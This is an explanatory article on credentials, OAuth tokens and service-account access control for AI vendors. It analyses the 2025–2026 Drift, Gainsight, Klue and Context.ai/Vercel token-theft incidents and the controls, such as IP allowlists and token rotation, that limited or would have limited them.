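# Access controls for AI systems and service accounts in vendor environments

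## How accounts and credentials work inside an AI vendor

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who or what may use a system and what they may do there. It applies equally to people who type a password and to programs that log in to other programs without a person involved.

A company that buys an AI service cannot directly see much of how the accounts and credentials behind it work. The vendor, which runs the service, has its own staff logins, software accounts and keys to the models, and often the means to enter some of the customer's systems. All of this access depends on credentials, which are anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. A stolen credential lets someone else pose as its owner. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that credentials were involved at some point in 39% of cases, according to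 Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer*, a journalist's critique of the identity security market.

### One question, four checks

Suppose a manufacturer has bought an AI assistant for its sales staff, and an employee asks it which contracts run out next month. The employee makes a single request, but several systems check several different identities to handle it.

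When an employee of the manufacturer signs in, the vendor's application sends the browser to the manufacturer's identity provider, the system that holds the company's staff accounts. The application itself keeps no passwords for these employees. The identity provider asks for a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and then issues a signed identity token. The browser passes the token to the application, which verifies it and checks its own rules on what the employee may do. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes this sequence as typical for systems built on tokens.

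The application now sends the question to a language model, which the vendor may well rent from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. With this call, the application sends the vendor's key or token, rather than the employee's login, for the developer's server to check.

The model was not trained on the manufacturer's contracts, so the application looks them up in the sales database through a service account, an account that software uses and no person logs in to. The account has a token that the manufacturer's administrator approved months earlier, when the company connected the assistant to its sales data. Finally, the application shows the answer and logs it with the question and the records.

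| Step | Identity | Credential | System that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee opens the assistant | The employee | Password and second factor, then a signed identity token | The customer's identity provider, then the vendor's application |
| Application calls the model | The vendor | API key or short-lived access token | The model developer's server |
| Service account fetches the contracts | The vendor's service account | OAuth access token | The customer's sales database |
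| Application logs the answer | The application's logging account | Short-lived token from the cloud platform | The vendor's log storage |

Only the first row involves the employee's identity. The sales database receives only the service account's identity and returns whatever the administrator approved, which may be every contract in the company, even if this employee is allowed to open only one region's contracts. The vendor's application must then limit the employee to that region. A thief who copies the service account's token doesn't need the employee's password or phone.

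### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Every check in the table has two parts: authentication verifies that the caller is who it claims to be, and authorisation determines whether that caller may do what it has requested. RAND's *Access Controls*, a page in the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), makes this distinction, which also appears in servers' error messages. Under the internet standard for the most common kind of token, a server answers an expired or revoked token with error 401, "invalid token", and a valid token that doesn't permit the request with error 403, "insufficient scope".

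A stolen credential that still works passes authentication because the server cannot distinguish the copy from the original. Authorisation then limits the damage. Under the principle of least privilege, an account gets only the access its task needs, so the assistant in the example should be able to read contracts but not change them or access the payroll. RAND also repeats advice from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, to deny access by default and to check permissions on every request, not only at login.

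Least privilege also applies to how long access lasts. Standing access is permission that is always on. If an engineer at the vendor has standing access to customer logs, they can open any customer's logs at any time, and so can anyone who takes over their account. Just-in-time access is permission for one task and a limited period. The engineer asks to see one customer's logs for one support case, someone approves the request, and the permission expires after, say, four hours. Most service accounts have standing access because their work never stops.

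### Keys, tokens and workload identities

An API key is a fixed secret string that lets a program call a service. For instance, a script that sorts a shop's reviews every night reads the key from its settings and attaches it to each call to the model. Anthropic's *Authentication*, the manual page on access to the Claude models, distinguishes keys by whom they act for. A personal key acts as one user and stops working when that user loses access to the organisation. A service account key works until someone archives the service account. An older type, the workspace key, belongs to a project area, isn't tied to any user or service account, and keeps working after its creator leaves the company. Whoever creates a key also chooses its lifetime, from three hours to unlimited, subject to any maximum the organisation has set.

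OAuth is the usual way to let one application act in another on behalf of a user or a company. Before OAuth, people connected two services by giving one their password for the other. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this practice. The outside application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained more access than it needed. The owner could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed everything the password protected. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a specific permission with a specific lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service collects a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning the user's password.

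In the sales example, the assistant asks for access. The manufacturer's administrator logs in at the sales platform, not at the vendor, and approves the request. The platform's authorisation server checks that the request comes from the assistant and issues an access token. The assistant presents the token to the sales database, which validates it and returns the records.

The administrator approves the token's scope, which is the list of actions and data the token allows. A scope might include "read contracts" but not "delete contracts". *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each token allow only what its use requires and work at only one server, or at a small set of servers where one is not feasible. On every request, the server has to check that the token is meant for that server and that its scope covers the request,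 and refuse the request if either check fails.

Access tokens are usually short-lived. So that the administrator doesn't have to approve access again every hour, the authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A single approval can therefore keep a connection open for months or years, which makes the refresh token much more valuable to a thief than the access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that an application that can keep a secret of its own must identify itself when it uses a refresh token. This gives some protection, but an intruder inside the vendor's systems may find the refresh token and that secret in the same place.

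API keys and most OAuth tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that every holder can use in the same ways, without proving possession of a secret key. If a programmer pastes an API key into a public code repository, anyone who finds it can use it. Two measures reduce this risk. An IP allowlist accepts connections only from listed network addresses, so a copied key fails on the thief's own computer. Token binding ties a token to the client that received it by requiring the client to prove that it knows a separate secret when it presents the token, so a thief who copied only the token can't use it. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend binding for access tokens but do not require it.

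Workload identity removes the need for a stored secret. A workload is a running program, and the cloud platform it runs on can confirm its identity. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the steps. The platform gives the program a signed statement of what it is and where it runs. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which verifies the signature and checks the contents against a rule that the account's administrator wrote earlier. The rule specifies which programs, identified by which platform, may act as a particular service account. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token that lasts one hour by default, though the administrator can choose a lifetime between one minute and one day. By default, a signed statement that carries a serial number works only once, so a thief who copies it after use cannot use it again. A program on Google Cloud can get a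 short-lived OpenAI token through a similar exchange, described in OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud*.

Workload identity shortens the life of a credential but does not by itself limit what the credential can access. By default, these tokens give the same access as one of Anthropic's workspace keys. The shorter life also does not help if a long-lived secret can still be used to get tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a fixed cloud password that can produce the signed statements needed to get one. Anyone who steals that password can get as many new tokens as they like.

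### What a thief might want

An AI vendor holds more than one kind of valuable, and different accounts guard each.

- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere, outside any control of its developer. RAND, in a 2024 report on securing them, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. Many vendors that only rent a model never hold any.
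- Model endpoints are the network addresses at which a model answers. A thief with a key to an endpoint cannot copy the model but can use it, at the key owner's expense and under the key owner's name.
- The build pipeline is the automated system that tests, packages and releases the vendor's software or models. Its service accounts can put code in front of every customer at once.
- Prompts and logs contain what customers' staff asked and what the assistant fetched for them. In the sales example, the log gradually fills with copies of contracts. Only tenant isolation, the separation of one customer's data and processes from another's on shared machines, keeps a fault in one customer's account from exposing the rest.
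- Stored credentials for customers' other systems let the assistant do its work, and they let a thief do the same: in August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to export Salesforce data from more than 700 organisations, by Security Point Break's account.

For most customers, the stored credentials deserve the closest look. Stolen model weights harm the developer first, while stolen tokens let an attacker move from the vendor's systems into the customer's own, which may hold far more data than the customer ever sent to the assistant.

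### Why service accounts are harder to govern than people

A service account at Anthropic has no email address, no password and no way to log in to the management console. This prevents phishing, since there is no password for anyone to enter on a fake page. Service accounts also can't use a second factor, the most effective safeguard for human logins, because a program has no phone on which to approve a login and the prompt would stop its work. Anyone who copies the credential therefore needs nothing else to use the account.

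Service accounts are also easy to leave open by mistake. When an employee leaves, the personnel department knows and somebody closes the account, but nothing similar happens when a project ends. OWASP calls this failure improper offboarding and put it at the top of its January 2025 list of risks from non-human accounts, according to Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?*. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, argues that tools made for human users do not fit accounts that run without a person present. Its 2026 count found that 64% of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026, as cited in Aembit's *OWASP's Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*. GitGuardian and Aembit both earn money from the problem, but this sort of figure is more reliable than most in the field because a leaked secret either works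 or does not.

If five programs share one key, the log cannot show which of them made a given request, and people are reluctant to revoke the key because doing so could break the other four. AI agents, programs in which a model chooses the actions, are the newest kind of account holder. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running them on shared API keys. Vendors have begun to offer a remedy. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes separate service accounts for separate programs, each with its own roles and its own trail in the audit log, the record of who or what used which access, when and from where. Separate accounts make it possible to trace each request to a program, but forgotten accounts remain a problem because a service account key keeps working until it expires or someone deletes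 it or archives the account.

It is hard to find out how many such accounts exist. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human one. Identra quotes a ratio of 82 to 1 from CyberArk, which sells identity products. Security Point Break gives a ratio of 80 to 1 from the consultancy KPMG and a common range of 25 to 50 at a 2026 industry conference. It argues that if the people selling the solution cannot agree within a factor of three, they have not measured anything. Including the figure of 144, the estimates differ by nearly a factor of six. Part of the spread is probably because the counts include different things; a service account with four keys can count as one identity or five. The companies counted are also rarely a random sample. The ratios support little more than the claim that machine accounts outnumber people in large companies.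 A customer learns more by asking a vendor for a list of the service accounts that can reach the customer's data, with a named owner for each.

Programs have an advantage over people as account holders because they are predictable. An AI sales assistant connects from the same few servers, reads the same few tables, and has no reason to log in from a hotel in another country. Strict limits on where it can connect from and what it can access would frustrate a person but don't hinder the program. Departures from its routine are also easy to notice if someone is monitoring the account.

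### Measuring the harm of a stolen credential

Since credentials differ so much, it helps to ask the same four things of each: what it reaches, how long it works, from where it works, and how soon somebody notices misuse. Scope and least privilege govern reach. IP allowlists and token binding govern place. The remaining two interact, and a small formula makes the interaction clear. Let L be the time until the credential expires, D the time until somebody notices the misuse, and R the time it then takes to revoke the credential, that is, to make it stop working. The thief's window W is

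W = min(L, D + R).

A stolen API key with no expiry date works until the vendor notices the theft and revokes the key. If the vendor notices after ten days and deletes the key an hour later, the thief has had access for ten days and an hour. A stolen one-hour access token gives the thief at most an hour, even if nobody ever notices. A stolen refresh token allows longer access, because the thief can use it to get new access tokens until someone revokes it.

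For some tokens, R is the weak spot. A server that validates a token by its signature does not check with the issuer whether the token is still good. Such designs scale well, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that they sacrifice some security because the ability to revoke tokens is limited. In the worst case, revocation has no effect before the token expires, so W equals L however alert the security team is. This is the best argument for limiting token lifetimes to minutes where nobody can revoke a token quickly.

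D tends to be the least certain term. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases of token theft, people detected the misuse only by monitoring account activity and the cloud provider's logs. Rotation, which means replacing credentials on a schedule, caps L for thefts that nobody detects, as long as the old credential stops working when the new one takes over.

A stolen token that expires quickly is still dangerous if it grants broad access. An hour is enough time to copy a customer database if the token permits bulk reading. Restricting where a token can be used can matter even more than limiting how long it lasts. If the sales database accepts the assistant's token only from the vendor's servers, a thief can't use it from anywhere else, but an intruder who already controls one of those servers gets everything the token allows.

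### Who sets which control

Cloud providers and their customers have long divided security duties. Galluzzo and Regenscheid give an example for software that a customer rents and uses over the internet. The provider secures the buildings, hardware and networks, issues and signs the tokens, runs the vaults for secrets, and logs its own infrastructure. The customer decides who may use the application and what they may do, sets up second factors, manages the application's secrets and sessions, and logs what happens in the application. Both are responsible for incident response, continuous monitoring and user education. Their draft addresses US federal agencies, and NIST released the final version in September 2026.

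An AI vendor that connects to other systems does not fit this scheme neatly. The vendor is itself a customer of a cloud provider and often of a model developer. It also stores secrets that open the customer's systems, so a duty that the draft places with the customer, the management of application secrets, in practice lies partly with the vendor. For the sales assistant the division looks roughly like this:

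| Who must act | Controls |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Safe storage of customers' tokens; just-in-time access for its own staff; tenant isolation; security of the build pipeline; removal of its own unused service accounts |
| Customer | The scope it approves for each connection; second factors for its employees; removal of people who leave; ending connections it no longer uses |
| Both | IP allowlists; token binding; workload identity; revocation; audit logs; response to incidents |

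Controls in the bottom row are the easiest to miss, because each party can assume the other has handled them. An IP allowlist in the sales database works only if the vendor sends its traffic from fixed addresses and tells the customer which ones. Token binding works only if the vendor's software can prove possession of a secret and the sales platform requires that proof. Even if the vendor logs every request, the log is of no use to a customer who can't obtain it or has no one to read it. The customer can usually revoke the connection from its own side, but the vendor often learns of a theft first, and the customer's D then includes the time the vendor takes to report it.

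Workload identity can be a good way to divide access control between a customer and a vendor. Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* describes a trial feature that lets Claude call a customer's Google Cloud systems with a short-lived identity token. The customer grants access on its own side beforehand, and the vendor holds no long-lived key for that connection that a thief could steal.

Customers can configure only what a vendor allows. Galluzzo and Regenscheid ask cloud providers to let customers adjust security features as far as practical, and to be open about the architecture behind those features, because agencies cannot always see as much as they need to of the services they buy. A private company with less bargaining power than the US government will often see less. If the vendor offers only a fixed "read everything" scope, a customer who is supposed to choose a narrow scope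 can only decide whether to buy the product.

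## Salesloft Drift, 2025: stolen customer tokens and a control that stopped their use

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Drift connects to its customers' other systems, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support cases. To make these connections, it held OAuth tokens for hundreds of companies. In August 2025 an intruder used those tokens to copy the companies' data.

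The intruder used Cloudflare's Drift token to take the text of its support cases (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects other companies' websites. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the intruder also tried a token for Okta but got nothing. Okta, also a Drift customer, sells software for managing logins.

### From source code to customers' tokens

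Salesloft's security notices page, the *Trust Center*, summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Mandiant found the earliest trace of the intruder on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically.

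The attackers did some of this with personal access tokens, strings that let a program act on GitHub as a particular user. They used these tokens to look around and list secrets. They also copied environment secrets, the passwords and keys that a program reads from its settings when it starts. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens.

The summaries do not explain how the intruder first got into GitHub or what gave them access to the Amazon account. The environment secrets could explain the Amazon access, since such settings often include cloud keys, but this is a guess. The repairs are more informative. Salesloft stopped allowing personal access tokens and outside collaborators to access GitHub, and it replaced the secrets found in its code.

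The intrusion began 139 days before 8 August, the first day anyone is known to have used a customer's token. Mandiant lists calls through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts, among the suspicious activity. If any of those calls came before August, an alert on them could have ended the intrusion before any customer lost data. Mandiant also confirmed that Drift's systems were separate from Salesloft's main product. That safeguard held, and Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the main product.

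### Ten days of exports

Google's advisory on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August or earlier to at least 18 August. The intruder counted the records in a company's Salesforce account, exported them in bulk, and then searched the copies for credentials for other systems, such as Amazon access keys, passwords, and tokens for the cloud database Snowflake. The intruder later deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

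Google's Austin Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Others often omit "potentially" when they repeat the number. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for instance, says attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 organizations. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives about 760 Salesforce accounts and 1.5 billion records, but those figures came from the attackers. The available figures seem to support an estimate of several hundred victims, but nothing more exact.

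The damage went beyond Salesforce. In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft said the problem did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. For the eight days before that advice, customers who trusted Salesloft's first notice had no reason to secure their other Drift connections.

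Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself. But some customers had also created API keys in other products and pasted them into Drift. Salesloft could not cancel those, so the customers had to revoke them in each product themselves.

### Cloudflare's timeline

Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare's investigators later reconstructed the intruder's actions to the second. All times are in UTC.

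| Time, August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14:08 | The intruder logs in with the stolen Drift credential and lists the types of record in the account |
| 13 August, 19:33 | They study how support cases are structured and run a first broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | They count accounts, contacts and users, and look up how many requests Salesforce permits |
| 16 August, 19:28 | They count the support cases |
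| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | They export the text of the cases, working from a new address |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | They delete the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The intruder could use the token from the evening of 12 August until some time on 20 August, which is between seven and eight days. The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, about one three-thousandth of that window. In the formula W = min(L, D + R), almost all of the window was D, the time until somebody noticed, because Salesloft revoked the connections on the day it detected the problem.

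### Which controls would have come in time

Cloudflare afterwards chose to rotate the secrets of all outside services connected to its Salesforce account every week. About 109 hours passed between the intruder's first login and the export. A weekly rotation on a day unrelated to the attack would have had a 65% chance of falling between the two (109 of 168 hours). If the intruder already held Cloudflare's token on 8 August, when the thefts elsewhere began, a weekly rotation would certainly have fallen between that date and the export.

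Rotation would probably have worked here, but only because the intruder was slow. An intruder who expects a token to stop working within a week can run the three-minute job on the first evening. Rotation also puts the new token in the same store as the old one. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September, and an intruder who could still read the store could have copied the new token too.

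Short-lived access tokens offer less protection than they appear to. An hour is long enough for this export, though the intruder logged in on four different days and would have needed a new token each time. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens. In that case, L in the formula is the lifetime of the refresh token, which at Salesforce could be years.

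Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, its rules for companies whose products connect to the platform, now requires refresh tokens that work only once. Each time the vendor's software trades a refresh token for a new access token, it also gets a new refresh token, and the old one stops working. A stolen copy therefore works only until the vendor's next renewal. If the thief renews first, the vendor's own attempt fails, and an engineer who investigates the failure may discover the theft. Two parts of the vendor's software renewing at the same moment can also cause this failure, so it doesn't prove a theft.

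An alert on large exports would have come too late unless a program acted on it, because no security team can read an alert, understand it and cut a connection within 202 seconds. An alert on unfamiliar addresses could first have fired at 22:14 on 12 August, four and a half days before the large export. Some data would still have left with the broad query of 13 August if the response took more than 21 hours. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), which treats Drift and two later thefts as one pattern, explains that customers missed the signs because the queries came through an approved application and set off none of the usual login alarms. Microsoft now sells an alert for a connected application that calls from a new address. Someone still has to collect the logs, and Cloudflare concedes that records of traffic between two outside services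 can be hard to capture.

IP address restrictions would have blocked the intruder earliest, at the first login. Salesloft kept a list of the IP addresses Drift's servers used to connect to customers' systems, and the intruder connected from rented machines whose addresses were not on it.

None of these controls limits what a token can read. A website chatbot has to create support cases, but it probably does not need to read every old one. Cloudflare advises auditing each connected application for the minimum access it needs and not using administrator accounts for vendors.

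### Three days without a notice

In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft reported a security issue in Drift and asked administrators to log in and reconnect Salesforce. Cloudflare had no sign that the issue affected its own data until 23 August, six days after the intruder obtained the case text.

Revoking Drift's token did not protect the secrets in that text. Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste keys or logs into a case, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen material. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August, nine to twelve days after the export, and saw no suspicious use of them. Cloudflare could replace these tokens because it had issued them, but a password for another company's system could be changed only by its owner. Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export. For such secrets, D includes the delay at Salesloft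 followed by the delay at Cloudflare.

Asking customers to reconnect was risky because those who complied gave Drift a new token before anyone knew how the intruder had got in. Salesloft saw no evidence of further misuse after the revocation, but it took Drift offline on 5 September and did not restore it until 16 September.

A similar gap occurred in June 2026 at Klue, which sells an AI platform for tracking competitors. Huntress (2026), a security company and Klue customer, reports that Klue revoked its customers' tokens quickly and, on 13 June, sent a general alert that did not identify which customers had lost data. On 16 June, some Huntress staff received an extortion email.

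### The token that failed at Okta

When Okta learned of the Drift theft, its security team searched its logs and found attempts to access an Okta Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. The attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from listed IP addresses, and these came from unlisted ones. The team later found that the attempts matched traces of the attacker that Google had published.

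Okta says the preparation took significant effort. It restricted the IP addresses from which both programs and people could connect, so every employee had to reach Salesforce through a company network with fixed exit addresses.

An allowlist for a program works like this:

1. The vendor declares the addresses from which its servers will call.
2. The customer's administrator enters those addresses in the platform that holds the data, as a condition on that connection.
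3. On each request the platform compares the sender's address with the list and refuses any other, even if the token is valid.

A thief cannot get around this control by forging the sender's address on a request, because the server's replies would go to the forged address and the connection would never form.

Token binding ties a token to a program instead of a location, and there are two common ways to do it. One is mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are. When a person opens a secure website, normally only the site presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the vendor's program also presents one and proves by a calculation that it holds the matching private key. The authorisation server records a fingerprint of that certificate in the token. When the program later requests data, it must present the same certificate and prove again that it holds the key.

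DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, does the same without certificates. The program generates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the program sends a short signed statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. The data server checks the signature against the key in the token and rejects a statement that is old or meant for another address. A thief who copies both the token and one signed statement can therefore do very little with them.

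Both methods depend on where the private key is stored. If Drift had kept such keys beside its customers' tokens, the intruder could have stolen both. It is much harder to steal a key from a hardware module that signs on request but never releases the key.

### What Okta demands of suppliers

Since late 2023, according to Okta, the company has required a set of controls from every critical supplier of online software. Five of them concern identity and access:

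- The product must accept logins through the customer's own identity provider (single sign-on).
- It must let the customer create and remove accounts automatically, so that people who leave lose access.
- It must be able to restrict people's logins to listed addresses.
- It must be able to restrict programs to listed addresses and to known clients.
- It must supply logs and alerts good enough to detect misuse as it happens.

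The fourth requirement was the one that mattered in August 2025. It also makes the fifth easier to meet, because a call from an unlisted address is easy to spot in the log. Okta admits that some suppliers still don't meet all its requirements and says it keeps pressing them to do so. Smaller customers will have less leverage over their suppliers.

### Gainsight: old tokens, same method

Gainsight sells software for managing relationships with existing customers, and it too connects to Salesforce with OAuth tokens. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed calls made with Gainsight's tokens from IP addresses that were not Gainsight's, and it revoked all of Gainsight's active tokens. The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens.

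Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, by its technology chief, Prem Parameswaran, reports the investigators' findings. The oldest token dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023. The attackers tested about 250 of them on 22 October 2025 and used the ones that still worked from 16 to 19 November. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says the unauthorised access began on 23 October. The alert also lists a tool signature that investigators had already seen in the Drift thefts. Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident* reported three suspected victims in the first days, while Okta later wrote of more than 200 organisations.

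Nobody has established where the tokens came from. Okta writes that attackers compromised Gainsight, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The *Mandiant Investigation Summary* published by Gainsight reports no trace of an active attacker in Gainsight's logs, but the logs cover only one year and the file must be older than that. Gainsight therefore acted as if the tokens had leaked from its own systems.

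The attackers gave a different account, saying that secrets from the Drift theft had led them to Gainsight. This is partly plausible, because Gainsight was also a Drift victim. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Gainsight acknowledged this on 3 September 2025. But the age of the tokens does not fit the account well, because a thief who broke into Gainsight in the autumn of 2025 should have obtained current ones. The Drift data might have contained an old file, but no one has shown that it did.

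Rotating tokens would have helped at Drift only by luck, but in the Gainsight case even yearly rotation would have made all 285 tokens worthless, provided that the old ones stopped working. If the leak happened around August 2023, the tokens stayed useful to a thief for about 27 months. By late November 2025, only about 23% of them remained in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the rest. Gainsight does not say how many of the 285 still opened a Salesforce account, and replacing a token in one system doesn't always cancel it in the other.

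### How much the comparison proves

Okta, also a Gainsight customer, was unharmed in this second theft and credits the same controls. However, it describes no blocked attempt this time, and the file held only 285 tokens, so Okta's may not have been among them. The August result is much stronger evidence because Okta could identify specific attempts and the rule that stopped them.

Even so, Okta and Cloudflare are only two firms, and nobody assigned the address limits at random. A company willing to route every employee through fixed addresses is probably careful in other ways too. Okta also sells identity products, including support for DPoP, and both of its posts urge readers to adopt a standard that it promotes. Unlike companies that lost data, which had to tell their customers, companies that refused the token had little reason to announce it or even to look. A better test would compare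 losses across all the Drift customers whose tokens the intruder tried, between those that limited Drift's access by address and those that did not.

Such a test isn't needed to show that the mechanism works. A server that accepts connections only from listed IP addresses will reject an attacker who tries to use a stolen token from a rented machine that isn't on the list, and this happened at least once in August 2025.

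### What Salesforce changed

Gainsight tightened its own connection first, with shorter-lived, single-use refresh tokens and a rule that renewals succeed only from trusted addresses (Brown, 2026, *Gainsight CS*). Salesforce then required similar measures, by 11 May 2026, of every partner whose application runs in more than two customers' live systems. Refresh tokens must work only once and expire after 30 days without use, and partners must list the addresses from which they renew tokens. Salesforce also requires PKCE, which makes the program that finishes a connection prove that it also started it. PKCE protects the approval step and would not have helped against tokens that Drift had already stored.

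The address rule is narrower than Okta's because it restricts requests for new tokens but not requests for data. Someone who steals a live access token can still use it from anywhere until it expires, and the attacker took Cloudflare's cases in under four minutes. A customer that wants Okta's protection also has to restrict data requests by address.

Adoption has also been slow. Lightico, a Salesforce partner, told its customers that Salesforce had notified partners on 27 May and would enforce the controls by 25 June. The attack on Klue began on 11 June, two weeks before that deadline. Docusign (2026), a far larger vendor, was still rolling the controls out in early August. The controls can also disrupt customers' work. Gainsight found that Salesforce was ending its connections a fixed 30 days after approval, even when they were in constant use, and data transfers could stop until an administrator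 approved the connection again.

### When an allowlist fails

An allowlist can fail if it includes addresses that the vendor doesn't use. Drift ran in Amazon's cloud, and so did the first machine that the intruder used against Cloudflare. A customer that had allowed all of Amazon's addresses as a shortcut would have let that machine in. Salesforce prevents such broad lists for token renewals by limiting partners to 256 addresses.

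Short lists take more work to maintain because cloud services often change addresses as they add and remove machines. If the vendor's addresses change before the customer updates the list, the connection breaks. Cequence (2025), a security vendor, names these changing ranges as the main difficulty and recommends a separate list for each integration where possible. If a list isn't practical, the customer can still watch for tokens being used from outside the vendor's published ranges.

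An IP allowlist can also exist without having any effect. According to an older version of Salesforce's manual, address limits apply to most connections only if an administrator has set them on the profile of the user that the application runs as. One option enforces the limits but relaxes them for refresh tokens, the tokens a thief most wants. A customer can check whether the limits work by asking the vendor to make a test call from an unlisted address.

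An intruder working from inside the vendor's network is harder to stop. At Klue, the attackers got in with a credential that the company had created for a prototype it later abandoned, and had never removed. They ran commands on Klue's servers and installed code there that collected customers' tokens. They could have sent their queries from those servers through Klue's usual addresses. An allowlist would have let those queries through, and so would token binding if the servers could use the private keys. Instead, the attackers queried customers' data from outside addresses, and a strict allowlist would have blocked those queries.

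If an intruder does stay inside, the customer has to rely on narrow scope and on recognising behaviour that doesn't fit the program. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) describes attackers' scripts that requested as much data as they could get, including tables too large to return and tables the account had no permission to read. These requests filled the logs with errors that Klue's own software would not normally cause.

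## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: one employee's grant to an AI tool

Vercel runs a cloud platform on which other companies host their websites and applications. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had read keys and passwords that some of those companies had stored with it. The intruder came in through Context.ai, a small maker of AI tools. Unlike Drift's customers, who had chosen to connect Drift to their data, Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. One Vercel employee had signed up for a Context.ai product and connected a work Google account to it.

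### From an AI office suite to customers' keys

Context.ai released the product, AI Office Suite, in June 2025, and anyone could sign up. Its AI agents produced presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications, through a connection that a third company supplied. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) and the incident bulletin from Vercel (2026) together give this sequence:

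1. An intruder entered Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai noticed and stopped the intrusion in March 2026.
2. Before Context.ai shut the environment down, the intruder probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.
3. With one of those tokens the intruder got into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account and took it over.
4. The Google account led to the employee's account at Vercel, and from there to Vercel's internal systems.
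5. Inside, the intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts, wherever customers had not marked them "sensitive".

Neither company has explained how the intruder used a token to take control of the whole account. If the token gave access to mail, the intruder might have found login links or password resets there, but that is a guess.

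Vercel initially identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It has not published a total. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

CyberScoop noted that each company put some of the blame on the other. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai's compromised application. Context.ai replied that the employee had granted "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel's own Google settings appeared to have allowed this. The two accounts are compatible, because the token was stolen from Context.ai and Vercel's settings apparently let one employee give that token broad access.

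### Two months or twenty-two

Vercel gives no date for the start of the intrusion. The security company Hudson Rock says in *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* that it likely began with a February 2026 infection of a Context.ai employee's computer by Lumma, a program that steals saved passwords and tokens. CyberScoop reports that the employee had been searching for cheats for the game Roblox.

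Some secondary accounts date the compromise to 2024. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) originally gave June 2024, 22 months before the disclosure, but on 21 April Trend Micro corrected this to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) still gave 2024 on 22 April. The earlier date is also hard to reconcile with Context.ai's release of the suite in June 2025.

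Trend Micro points out that many Google Workspace plans keep OAuth activity logs for only six months by default. Those logs would cover a two-month intrusion, but not most of a 22-month one.

### What the employee approved

Before an application gets a token for someone's Google data, Google shows that person a consent screen that names the application and lists the scopes it requests, such as reading mail or editing files. The grant covers only what that user can reach, so a junior employee can give the application access to their own mail and every shared file they can open, but not to the whole company's mail.

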